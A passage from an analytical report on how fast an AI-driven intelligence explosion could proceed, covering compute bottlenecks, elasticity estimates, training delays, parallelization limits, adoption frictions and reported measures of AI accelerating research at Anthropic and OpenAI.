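Here K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, both as multiples of today's amounts, and the result is the speed of software progress compared with today. The number ρ is another way of writing the elasticity, equal to 1 − 1/σ, so it is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. If ρ is negative and a lab adds more and more AI researchers, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the speed approaches a ceiling:

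top speed = 0.5^(1/ρ) × K

With today's compute, K is 1. The manufacturing estimate corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which gives a top speed of roughly six times today's, however many AI researchers there are and however clever they are. Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which give top speeds of about 2 to 100 times today's.

Progress would also slow from that ceiling, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Davidson could not tell how Epoch AI arrived at its claim that an explosion would end within one order of magnitude, but a simple calculation gives a similar result. If β is 1, each doubling of software halves the speed of progress at a given level of research effort. If progress started at six times today's speed, it would return to today's speed once software was about six times better. With the β of 0.25 that Davidson and Houlden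 use, software would first have to become about a thousand times better, so the claim depends on β as much as on the elasticity.

The ceiling is proportional to K, so a lab with ten times the experimental compute has a ceiling ten times as high. The next table, which leaves out duplicated work, applies the formula to a lab with 900 times today's research labour, the amount in Davidson and Houlden's forecast.

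| ρ | σ | Top speed with today's compute | Speed with 900 times the labour | Speed with ten times the experimental compute as well | Gain from the extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2× | 2× | 20× | 9.9-fold |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6× | 5× | 39× | 8.0-fold |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32× | 10× | 58× | 5.7-fold |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | 30× | 95× | 3.2-fold |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | no limit | 298× | 321× | 1.1-fold |

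Extra experimental compute shortens takeoff most when a lack of compute is what most limits research. If ρ is −1, labour substitutes poorly for compute, so the AI workforce achieves little on its own and nearly all further acceleration has to come from more compute. If labour and compute are good substitutes, the workforce is already so productive that running ten times as many experiments speeds it up by only 8 percent. People who doubt that software alone could produce a fast takeoff therefore have the strongest reason to expect a jump in compute to shorten takeoff.

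A jump in all the lab's research compute has a more predictable effect. With ten times the chips, the lab can run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments, so the formula gives exactly ten times the speed in every row of the table. Allowing for duplicated work with a λ of 0.6 reduces this to four times, the same result as when compute only runs AI researchers. If duplication affects the researchers but not their experiments, as Davidson and Houlden assume when calculating their initial speed-up, research is 6.3 times as fast.

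### Davidson's doubts about the ceiling

Davidson thinks the manufacturing figure is weak evidence about AI research. Economists typically measured it where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also count workers without allowing for how clever or fast they are. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

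Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones suggests that firms with a sudden surplus of labour cannot use it well until they find new ways of working. Davidson expects AIs that think very fast to reorganise their research within days or weeks, while a factory might need years. They could stop unpromising experiments early or run smaller ones, whereas a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea on a tiny model.

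He adds that researchers need compute mainly to run experiments, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Because both inputs grow together, the shortage that would limit progress never develops, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, even if labour and compute are strict complements. This works only if the compute needed for an experiment falls as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, which nobody has measured.

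A sceptic can answer that useful experiments must be close in size to the lab's largest training runs, which keep growing. Davidson replies, as he does to Josephson, that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so fewer such experiments are now possible. This is a good reply, but labs also hired many more researchers over the same period, which may have made up for the lost experiments.

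The top objection in Davidson's rough ranking is that labs have several ways to improve AI, so a shortage of compute stops progress only if it blocks all of them. Even if large experiments were impossible, AI researchers might still get far by extrapolating from small ones or building better software tools around existing models.

Davidson also finds it implausible that the top speed is below ten times today's, and fairly implausible that it is below 30 times. He therefore estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. This argument is weaker than the others because it rests on his own judgment and conversations with researchers about what a huge workforce could do, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low top speed.

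Davidson says that, within the range he considers, the exact value of ρ makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This seems to understate its effect, since by his own formula a lab with 900 times the labour is three times faster with ρ at 0 than at −0.2. Overall, he estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

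### What the labs' own spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation covers one company in one year, and there are only 27 of them. The method assumes that labs choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute, so changes in prices show how readily they replace one with the other:

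log(compute per researcher) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The estimate of σ from this equation is 2.58, so labour and compute would be good substitutes. But the equation leaves out the size of the labs' largest models. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replace compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near that size. They calculate this by dividing the lab's research compute by its training compute and multiplying by a constant for how well it can extrapolate from smaller tests. The estimate then falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

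The two versions give different results because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while large experiments became more expensive. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute as its price fell, which is how buyers behave when they can easily replace one thing with another. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a single experiment near their size rose relative to wages. By that measure, labs spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

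The difference matters a lot for the software feedback loop. In this report's notation, the conditions for an explosion with fixed compute are as follows.

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| σ equal to 1 | λ, multiplied by labour's weight in research, is greater than β |
| σ below 1 | β is below 0 |

If β is below 0, ideas get easier to find as software improves, and human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. These conditions rest on the assumption that better software does not reduce the compute each experiment needs, so they do not rebut Davidson's argument that it does.

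Neither estimate deserves much trust. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and similar sources. The research compute figures are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a lab can run never changed, but the second estimate is about that number. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first estimate uses better data, but if it were right, adding the size of the largest models to the equation should not have changed the result.

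Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They conclude that the limited data rule out a software explosion if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. They also conclude that nobody knows whether it does.

Under the second version, if a lab suddenly gets more chips and uses ten times as much compute for both training and research, its largest models grow tenfold, and so does the compute needed for each large experiment. The lab can run no more of these experiments than before, so its algorithms improve no faster. It still gets a better model straight away from the larger training run. To speed up its research as well, it would have to keep its largest models at the old size for a while and use the new chips for experiments.

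### Takeoff with a tenth of the compute

In a 2026 analysis, forecasters modified the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much longer takeoff would last if a company lost nine tenths of its compute. They assumed that the company would cut compute by the same proportion for experiments, running AI researchers and training the best models. They then compared how long the company would take to get from one level of capability to a higher one in two cases. In the first, compute and human labour stop growing when the company reaches the lower level. The second case is the same, except that compute also falls to a tenth at that point and stays there.

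Most models of takeoff estimate how good a company's best AI is by multiplying all the training compute the company has ever used by the quality of its current software. This works badly for a sudden loss of compute. If forecasters cut the accumulated compute tenfold, the company's best AI would instantly become much worse, although a company that loses chips keeps the AIs it has already trained. If they left the accumulated compute alone, every new algorithm would improve training runs from years ago without anyone repeating them, and the loss would seem to slow progress by only about half.

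The forecasters therefore applied each algorithm only to the compute that a company uses after discovering it:

dX/dt = T × A

Here X is the effective compute that has gone into the company's best AI, T is the physical compute it uses for training each year, and A is the efficiency of its software. The growth rate of X is T × A ÷ X, so when T falls tenfold, progress immediately becomes ten times slower. Progress then partly recovers, because software keeps improving while X grows slowly, so each year of training adds proportionally more to X. The recovery ends when X grows at the same rate as A.

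Software itself improves more slowly after the loss, for two reasons. The company can run fewer experiments, and it needs better software than before to reach the same capability with fewer chips, so it has already used up more of the easy ideas. If the loss reduces research effort by a factor of m, takeoff eventually becomes slower by a factor of

N = (m × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

The AI Futures Project's interviews and surveys suggest that a tenfold change in experimental compute changes research effort by a factor of about 2.5. With that figure, N is 5 if β is 1 and 6.3 if β is 2. If ideas hardly get harder to find, takeoff is only about 2.5 times slower, in line with the loss of research effort. If they get harder extremely quickly, better software cannot make up for any of the missing chips, and takeoff is ten times slower.

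The forecasters also ran the full model many times with different assumptions. Takeoff was about six times slower in the median case, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. The timing of the loss made little difference during takeoff. With their median assumptions, takeoff was 5.2 to 6 times slower if the loss came during takeoff, and about 5 times slower if it came two years before the automated coder. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, and much of the rest from how strongly research effort depends on experiments.

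The forecasters admit several simplifications. The model treats AI development as a single training run that never ends, while real companies sometimes start again from scratch. A company with a tenth of the chips would lose far more time by doing so, so the true slowdown is probably somewhat larger. The short formula also assumes that research effort responds to compute in the same way over the whole tenfold range. This is roughly true in the model during takeoff, when nearly all other work has to wait for experiments, but less certain today.

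Researchers' guesses about the importance of compute vary widely. According to Davidson and Houlden, the researchers interviewed by AI 2027's forecasters thought they would make progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That is a 1.7-fold reduction, well below the 2.5-fold figure. With 1.7 and a β of 1, the formula gives a takeoff about four times slower instead of five times. This estimate changes less than the guess because much of the slowdown comes from the loss of training compute.

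### Ten times as much compute

By the same formula, a tenfold increase in a lab's compute would make takeoff about six times faster in the median case. A takeoff that would have lasted two years with a fixed number of chips would last four months (80 percent interval: three to seven months) with ten times as many. With a tenth of the chips, it would last 12 years.

A gain in compute would probably shorten takeoff somewhat less than an equal loss would lengthen it. Experiments are the main bottleneck in the AI Futures Project's model, and giving a lab ten times as many chips would relieve it. At some point, though, the supply of good ideas for experiments would start to matter more, and further chips would add less. But a lab with abundant compute could also more easily train a new AI from scratch. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out this part of the benefit because it unrealistically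 assumes a continuous training run.

The speed-up is also largest at the start. With ten times the training compute, the lab's best AI initially improves ten times as fast, then slows towards six times as fast. Bigger training runs can close part of the gap to superintelligence without waiting for better algorithms. If the gap is a hundredfold in effective compute, a tenfold increase in training compute covers one of the two orders of magnitude.

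More chips would speed up the explosion more than they would extend it. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the initial speed makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast and doubles its top speed, but doesn't change the limit on how efficient software can become. If software can improve a millionfold before reaching that limit, it can do so with any number of chips, and having more of them mainly means it gets there sooner.

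### Before AGI or after it

These results all assume that the lab has the extra chips during takeoff. If the shock comes years earlier, part of its effect is gone before takeoff begins. The earlier example had a hundredfold jump well before AGI, with software improving at its usual pace. In that case, developers reach AGI with 6.5 times as many chips as on the ordinary trend, but with algorithms 6.5 times less efficient.

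Davidson and Houlden's median values give a rough estimate of how this changes the interval. The extra chips alone would make research 3.1 times faster. The less efficient algorithms would make it 1.8 times slower, because each AI researcher needs more compute, but also 1.6 times faster, because more easy improvements remain. Together, these effects would make takeoff 2.8 times faster. If the same hundredfold jump came just after AGI, research would go 16 times faster.

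If software progress depends entirely on compute, the early shock does not shorten takeoff. The hundredfold jump brings AGI forward by 2.9 years, and compute would have grown a hundredfold in that time anyway. Developers therefore reach AGI with the same chips and algorithms they would otherwise have had 2.9 years later. Whitfill and colleagues' model, which leaves out a software explosion, gives this result once algorithms have caught up with the jump. In that model, only a lasting change in the growth of compute changes the length of takeoff.

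Lasting changes in compute also matter in the AI Futures Project's model. With one forecaster's settings, the automated coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence follows 1.3 years later. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, the automated coder arrives in 2039 and takeoff lasts well over five years. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the automated coder arrives in early 2031, less than a year and a half late, but takeoff lasts about four years. A chip shortage that starts shortly before AGI could therefore lengthen takeoff much more than it delays AGI.

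A sudden gain in compute would help most after AI has taken over research, but large new data centres take years to build, so a lab in the middle of a takeoff would have to use existing chips. The full-speed lab in *Agreements Have a Clock* uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers. If it stopped serving them and moved that compute to capability research, it would have 1.9 times as much for that research, and progress would be about 1.4 times faster by the paper's square-root rule. To get a tenfold increase within months, it would have to take over most of the chips that other companies were using.

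## Delays that more compute does not remove

More chips let a lab do more things at once, but some steps have to wait for others to finish. A model has to finish training before it can help design its successor, and a new chip design is no use until a factory has made the chips. The growth equations used so far leave out these waits. In them, progress is continuous and speeds up as soon as a lab adds compute or improves its software.

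### Generation time

Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, from one AI system to its improved successor. Biologists use the same term for populations, and physicists use it for nuclear chain reactions. The standard growth equation has no generation time. It assumes that every improvement, however small, immediately helps with the next one, which is how it can reach infinity on a particular date.

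Real feedback happens in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the feedback howl gets louder about every tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel from one to the other. A smooth curve describes such short steps well enough, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of ability. Growth can then be faster than exponential, but it cannot run to infinity. Ord proves that ability becomes infinite in a finite time only if two conditions both hold:

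T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Here Tₙ is the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ is the ability it adds. The rounds must shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the gains must not shrink so fast that their total is finite.

Easily meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If the rounds last a year, then half a year, a third of a year and a quarter, their total length has no limit, so ability never becomes infinite, however large the gains. If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, ability does become infinite, even if the gains shrink from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on.

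The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year. These doubling times add up to four years, at which point computers would be infinitely fast. But if every new generation of chips takes at least six months, computers are only 16 times as fast after four years, and from then on they double in speed every six months.

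Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times close to zero. An AI can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but the gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades.

He therefore thinks it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. While people do the research, progress is exponential. As AI takes over, the generations get shorter and growth speeds up. Once they can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, growth levels off as AI approaches some limit on its ability.

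A minimum generation time does not rule out a fast takeoff, because superintelligence does not require infinite ability. Suppose each generation takes three months and adds the square of the current ability. Starting from 2, ability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after a year. Real gains might be far smaller, but Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

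### Training runs of three months or more

Training is probably the longest delay in the software feedback loop. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, and that nobody has direct evidence of how much this would slow an intelligence explosion.

Their calculation of a tenfold acceleration in 17 months can be used to estimate the possible delay. In it, the software doublings shorten until the ninth takes only two weeks. If every doubling needed its own three-month training run, the nine would take 29 months. With one-month runs, they would take 18. These figures overstate the delay if one new model can include several doublings.

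Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, examines the same problem. In its simulations, retraining makes a software intelligence explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Unless the assumptions are very extreme, the explosion takes more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second. The slowdown is smaller if labs have already shortened their training runs by the time AI takes over the research.

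Labs could use more efficient methods to shorten training runs, but the shorter the run, the less the new model improves on the old one. If training becomes four times more efficient, a lab with a 90-day run can use four times as much effective compute in the same 90 days, use twice as much in 45 days, or train a model only as good as the old one in about three weeks.

A lab with more chips can run more experiments at once. It can also shorten each run by dividing the work among the chips, but only up to a point. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that training runs and experiments consist partly of computations that have to wait for earlier ones. Shortening a run further requires better technology, such as faster chips. A shock that brings faster chips would therefore reduce this delay more than one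 that only brings more chips of the same kind.

A lab can also avoid most of the wait by improving a model it already has. Post-training takes much less time than training a new model from scratch, and a lab can repeat it. If researchers find a way to run the existing model with less compute, the lab can run more copies of it as AI researchers without retraining it. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far such methods can go. This matters a lot for the takeoff interval, because a lab that could get most of the way to superintelligence through post-training might need only a few long training runs.

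### When a tenth of the work stays slow

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up the work that fills 90 of them. The other ten days go to waiting or to work that AI can't do. If AI finishes its part in one day, the project takes 11 days, which is about nine times as fast. Even if AI finishes its part instantly, the project still takes ten days, so it can never go more than ten times as fast.

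Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific research:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI can speed up, and S is how many times faster AI makes that share. In Duraisamy's example, AI makes 40 percent of the work 90 times faster, but the whole job gets done only about 65 percent faster.

| Share of work that stays slow | AI does the rest 10 times faster | AI does the rest 100 times faster | AI does the rest instantly |
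|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 10% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 1% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |
| 0.1% | 9.9× | 91× | 1,000× |

Extra compute does little for a lab that is already close to its maximum speedup. Suppose the lab running the 100-day project gets ten times as many chips, and AI's part shrinks from one day to a tenth of a day. The project then takes 10.1 days instead of 11, which is only 9 percent faster. Automating half of the remaining slow work would help much more, because it would double the maximum speedup.

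Amdahl's law is the strictest case, because it assumes that no amount of fast work can make up for the slow part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that how much AI can accelerate a field depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Weaker bottlenecks raise the limit. Tadepalli's model allows some substitution between tasks, so when AI can do 90 percent of them, its limit is about 370 times, instead of the ten times under Amdahl's law.

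The share of work that remains slow also shrinks as AI learns to do more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these two feedback effects together overcome diminishing returns, and bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

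Their simple simulation, fitted to trends in AI, reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5 percent automated. By Ord's theorem, growth cannot literally become infinite if there is a minimum generation time, so the six years are better understood as the time until growth becomes extremely fast. That is much longer than the months many people have in mind when they talk about a fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

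Many of these tasks would delay the arrival of AGI more than the step from AGI to superintelligence. The slow work left after AGI arrives would be mostly physical tasks, waiting, and decisions that people insist on making themselves. If a company required human approval for every large training run, for example, those approvals could still slow it down long after AI had surpassed the people giving them.

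### How many researchers can work at once?

Extra researchers help a lab only if it can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. If two teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery is worth almost nothing. By contrast, a company with twice as many factories can make at least twice as many products, because the new factories can do the same work as the old ones.

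The standard growth equation allows for some duplicated work, but it applies the same rule to a thousand researchers and to a billion, so enough of them could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity. With today's tools, no number of engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

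Trammell proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or "parallelization technology", the methods and tools that let many researchers work usefully at once. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but that could change if a lab suddenly has millions of them.

In his model, what happens after automation depends on how fast these methods improve. If they keep up with the growth in research effort, the standard forecasts still hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

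Difficulty coordinating AI researchers could greatly reduce the benefit of a compute shock. Suppose a lab has enough chips to run 20 million AI researchers but can coordinate only one million of them usefully. With ten times as many chips, it could run 200 million, but the extra researchers would add nothing until the lab found better ways to organise them. The estimate that ten times the compute makes takeoff about four times faster, which assumes a λ of 0.6, would then be far too high. The lab could still use the chips for larger training runs.

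AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything the others know, and copies can share code and experimental results directly. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement for this reason. But copies of today's models have the same biases and tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may be able to train AIs to think more differently. Smarter AIs would also speed up research even if their number stayed the same.

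Nobody knows how many AI agents can work on one problem before adding more stops helping. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

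### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could speed up its own development through software, chip design and chip production, and these three loops have very different delays. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, compares them. In the software loop, AI does the work of researchers at AI companies. In the chip design loop, it does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

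| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | about 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip design | Adapting factories and making a stock of new chips: many months | about 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | about 80% | 5 orders of magnitude, or 14 with all the sun's energy |

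Forethought calls these estimates very rough. They give the chance of acceleration for each loop on its own after full automation, and leave out human obstacles such as regulation. With all three loops running together, the estimated chance rises to about 90 percent.

The feedback loop in robot production is the most likely to accelerate, but it is also the slowest. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and if they also improve the design of robots, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Software progress is not guaranteed to accelerate in this way, because researchers may run out of easy ideas. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* similarly gives a few months for the feedback loop in algorithms and five to 20 years for the others.

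Forethought expects AI companies to automate software research first, partly because they have direct access to their own work and can generate the training data themselves. By contrast, knowledge of chip research often passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, and tests take place in the physical world. Chip production also needs advanced robots. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude and is followed by slower growth driven by chips. At the fifteenfold rate, three orders of magnitude equal about two and a half years of progress. If superintelligence needs more than that, the interval could include the time it takes to design chips and build factories.

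A sudden supply of chips would speed up the software loop first, because a lab can use them immediately. The lab could also assign some of its AI researchers to chip design, but every new design would still have to be manufactured. Chip production would gain the least, since extra chips don't make construction much faster until robots can do most of the work.

The two chip loops can also cause compute shocks. When better designs or new factories raise the growth rate of the chip supply, the software loop gets a lasting increase in compute. But this increase comes only after the delays in the table, so it is more likely to speed up the later part of a long takeoff than to start a short one.

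### Complexity inside the labs

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects AI to become essential to AI research without causing a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that the feedback loop loses efficiency as labs add compute and agents, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. He relies partly on the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that further progress would get harder as scientists learned more about intelligence. In the growth equation, that would mean a high β.

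Lambert thinks agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. He estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty of post-training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at other things. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he says that when he worked on a model called Tülu 3, a small set of examples meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving one score.

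Lambert also doubts that labs can make good use of thousands of agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. People will also keep deciding who gets the compute. Lambert thinks this will slow progress only slightly, but he considers companies unlikely to let AI researchers use billions of dollars' worth of compute without supervision.

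These objections are more convincing before AGI than after it. If AI can do everything the best human researchers do, it can also invent tasks for other AIs and judge the results, so human supervision need not limit the number of agents. Lambert replies that AIs will soon have the same trouble managing large groups. This is close to Trammell's argument and needs the same evidence. Lambert also accepts that AI could soon replace most remote workers, which many people would call AGI, without this leading to a fast takeoff.

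Lambert suggests checking his forecast by watching the share of compute that labs use for research. If extra research compute led to much faster progress, labs would move chips from serving customers to research, so a falling research share would suggest that he is right. But the share could also fall because a lab is serving more customers now to pay for more research later.

### Slow adoption and tests in the real world

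Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. They took 40 years to learn to put power wherever they needed it and rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan expects a similar delay while companies, workers and laws adapt to AI.

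Software companies already have some of these problems. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were about a third of software engineers' work before AI. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, connecting it to customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. By Amdahl's law, instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times faster. He also reports that the reliability of leading AI agents rose by just five or ten percentage points over about two years, while their accuracy rose sharply.

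Narayanan takes self-improving AI seriously but denies that it would automatically lead to superintelligence. Developing a medical treatment often requires trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and computation alone cannot replace them. He adds that some tasks have limits that no intelligence can overcome. Nobody can predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow too quickly. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this, and that people are already close to the limit on them.

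Kapoor debated the AI Futures Project's Eli Lifland in May 2025. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Lifland accepted that slow change was plausible but thought rapid progress much more likely. In his view, competition between companies and between the United States and China would push them to remove obstacles. In the AI 2027 scenario, for instance, the two governments create special economic zones with looser rules so that AI can spread faster.

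A stronger reply is that an AI company can develop superintelligence without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI. Chan and colleagues note that companies use new systems internally first, and could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, making the same argument. He accepts that robotics may take longer and that regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine or law, but says "once models can automate AI research itself, that's enough". The automated researchers could then work on the remaining obstacles.

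This reply is strong for delays in hospitals, law firms and factories. An AI could be far better than any person at designing medicines years before the first trial of one of its medicines ended. It would already count as superintelligent at that task, though patients would not yet have benefited. The reply is weaker for abilities that AI can learn only from the results of its work in the real world. It also does not address Narayanan's point about limits, because an AI cannot become far better than people at a task that people already do about as well as possible.

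Slow adoption could also lengthen the interval by leaving labs with less money and fewer chips. Labs need revenue or investors to pay for compute, and both depend partly on how many customers find AI useful. Chip production cannot become a fast feedback loop until companies throughout the supply chain use AI and robots. A lab might not need the extra money or chips if it could reach superintelligence through software alone, but if its software progress slowed early, it would have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

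## How far AI has sped up AI research so far

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones, so part of the software feedback loop is already running. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

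Anthropic's model Claude also did 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The 26 percent is work rated at the second-highest level, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction. More than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, but none of it was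 fully autonomous.

OpenAI's researchers rely on AI in much the same way, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In mid-August, its AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked in the research organisation. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. By OpenAI's measurements, it now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

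### Why these shares are not a speed-up

Neither of Anthropic's percentages measures how much faster its research goes. Suppose the work that Claude now does under light supervision used to take 26 percent of staff time. If Claude did that work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up the work it shares with people, or smaller, because people have to instruct it and check its work.

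Some of the work would never have been done without AI. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, such tasks made up 27 percent of employees' work with Claude. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one kind of software error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

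Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. METR researcher Thomas Kwa has tried to model what the increase implies about research. A reader of his analysis points out that if engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests either that AI also speeds up the other work or that much of the extra code is less valuable.

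A large gain in coding speed can also lead to a smaller gain in the speed of model development, because later steps cannot keep up. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing more code, and that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. An automated reviewer helps with code review. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website. At OpenAI, coding agents have made troubleshooting experiments less of a bottleneck. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with troubleshooting had fewer visitors in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. But OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

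Staff surveys are another way to estimate the overall gain. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey at Anthropic and found that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

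Even if researchers worked four times as fast, AI would not progress four times as fast, because experiments still need compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and says the AI Futures Project's model seems to require about eight times. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which would be about 40-fold if staff are right that the present gain is fourfold.

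### Measuring progress at Anthropic directly

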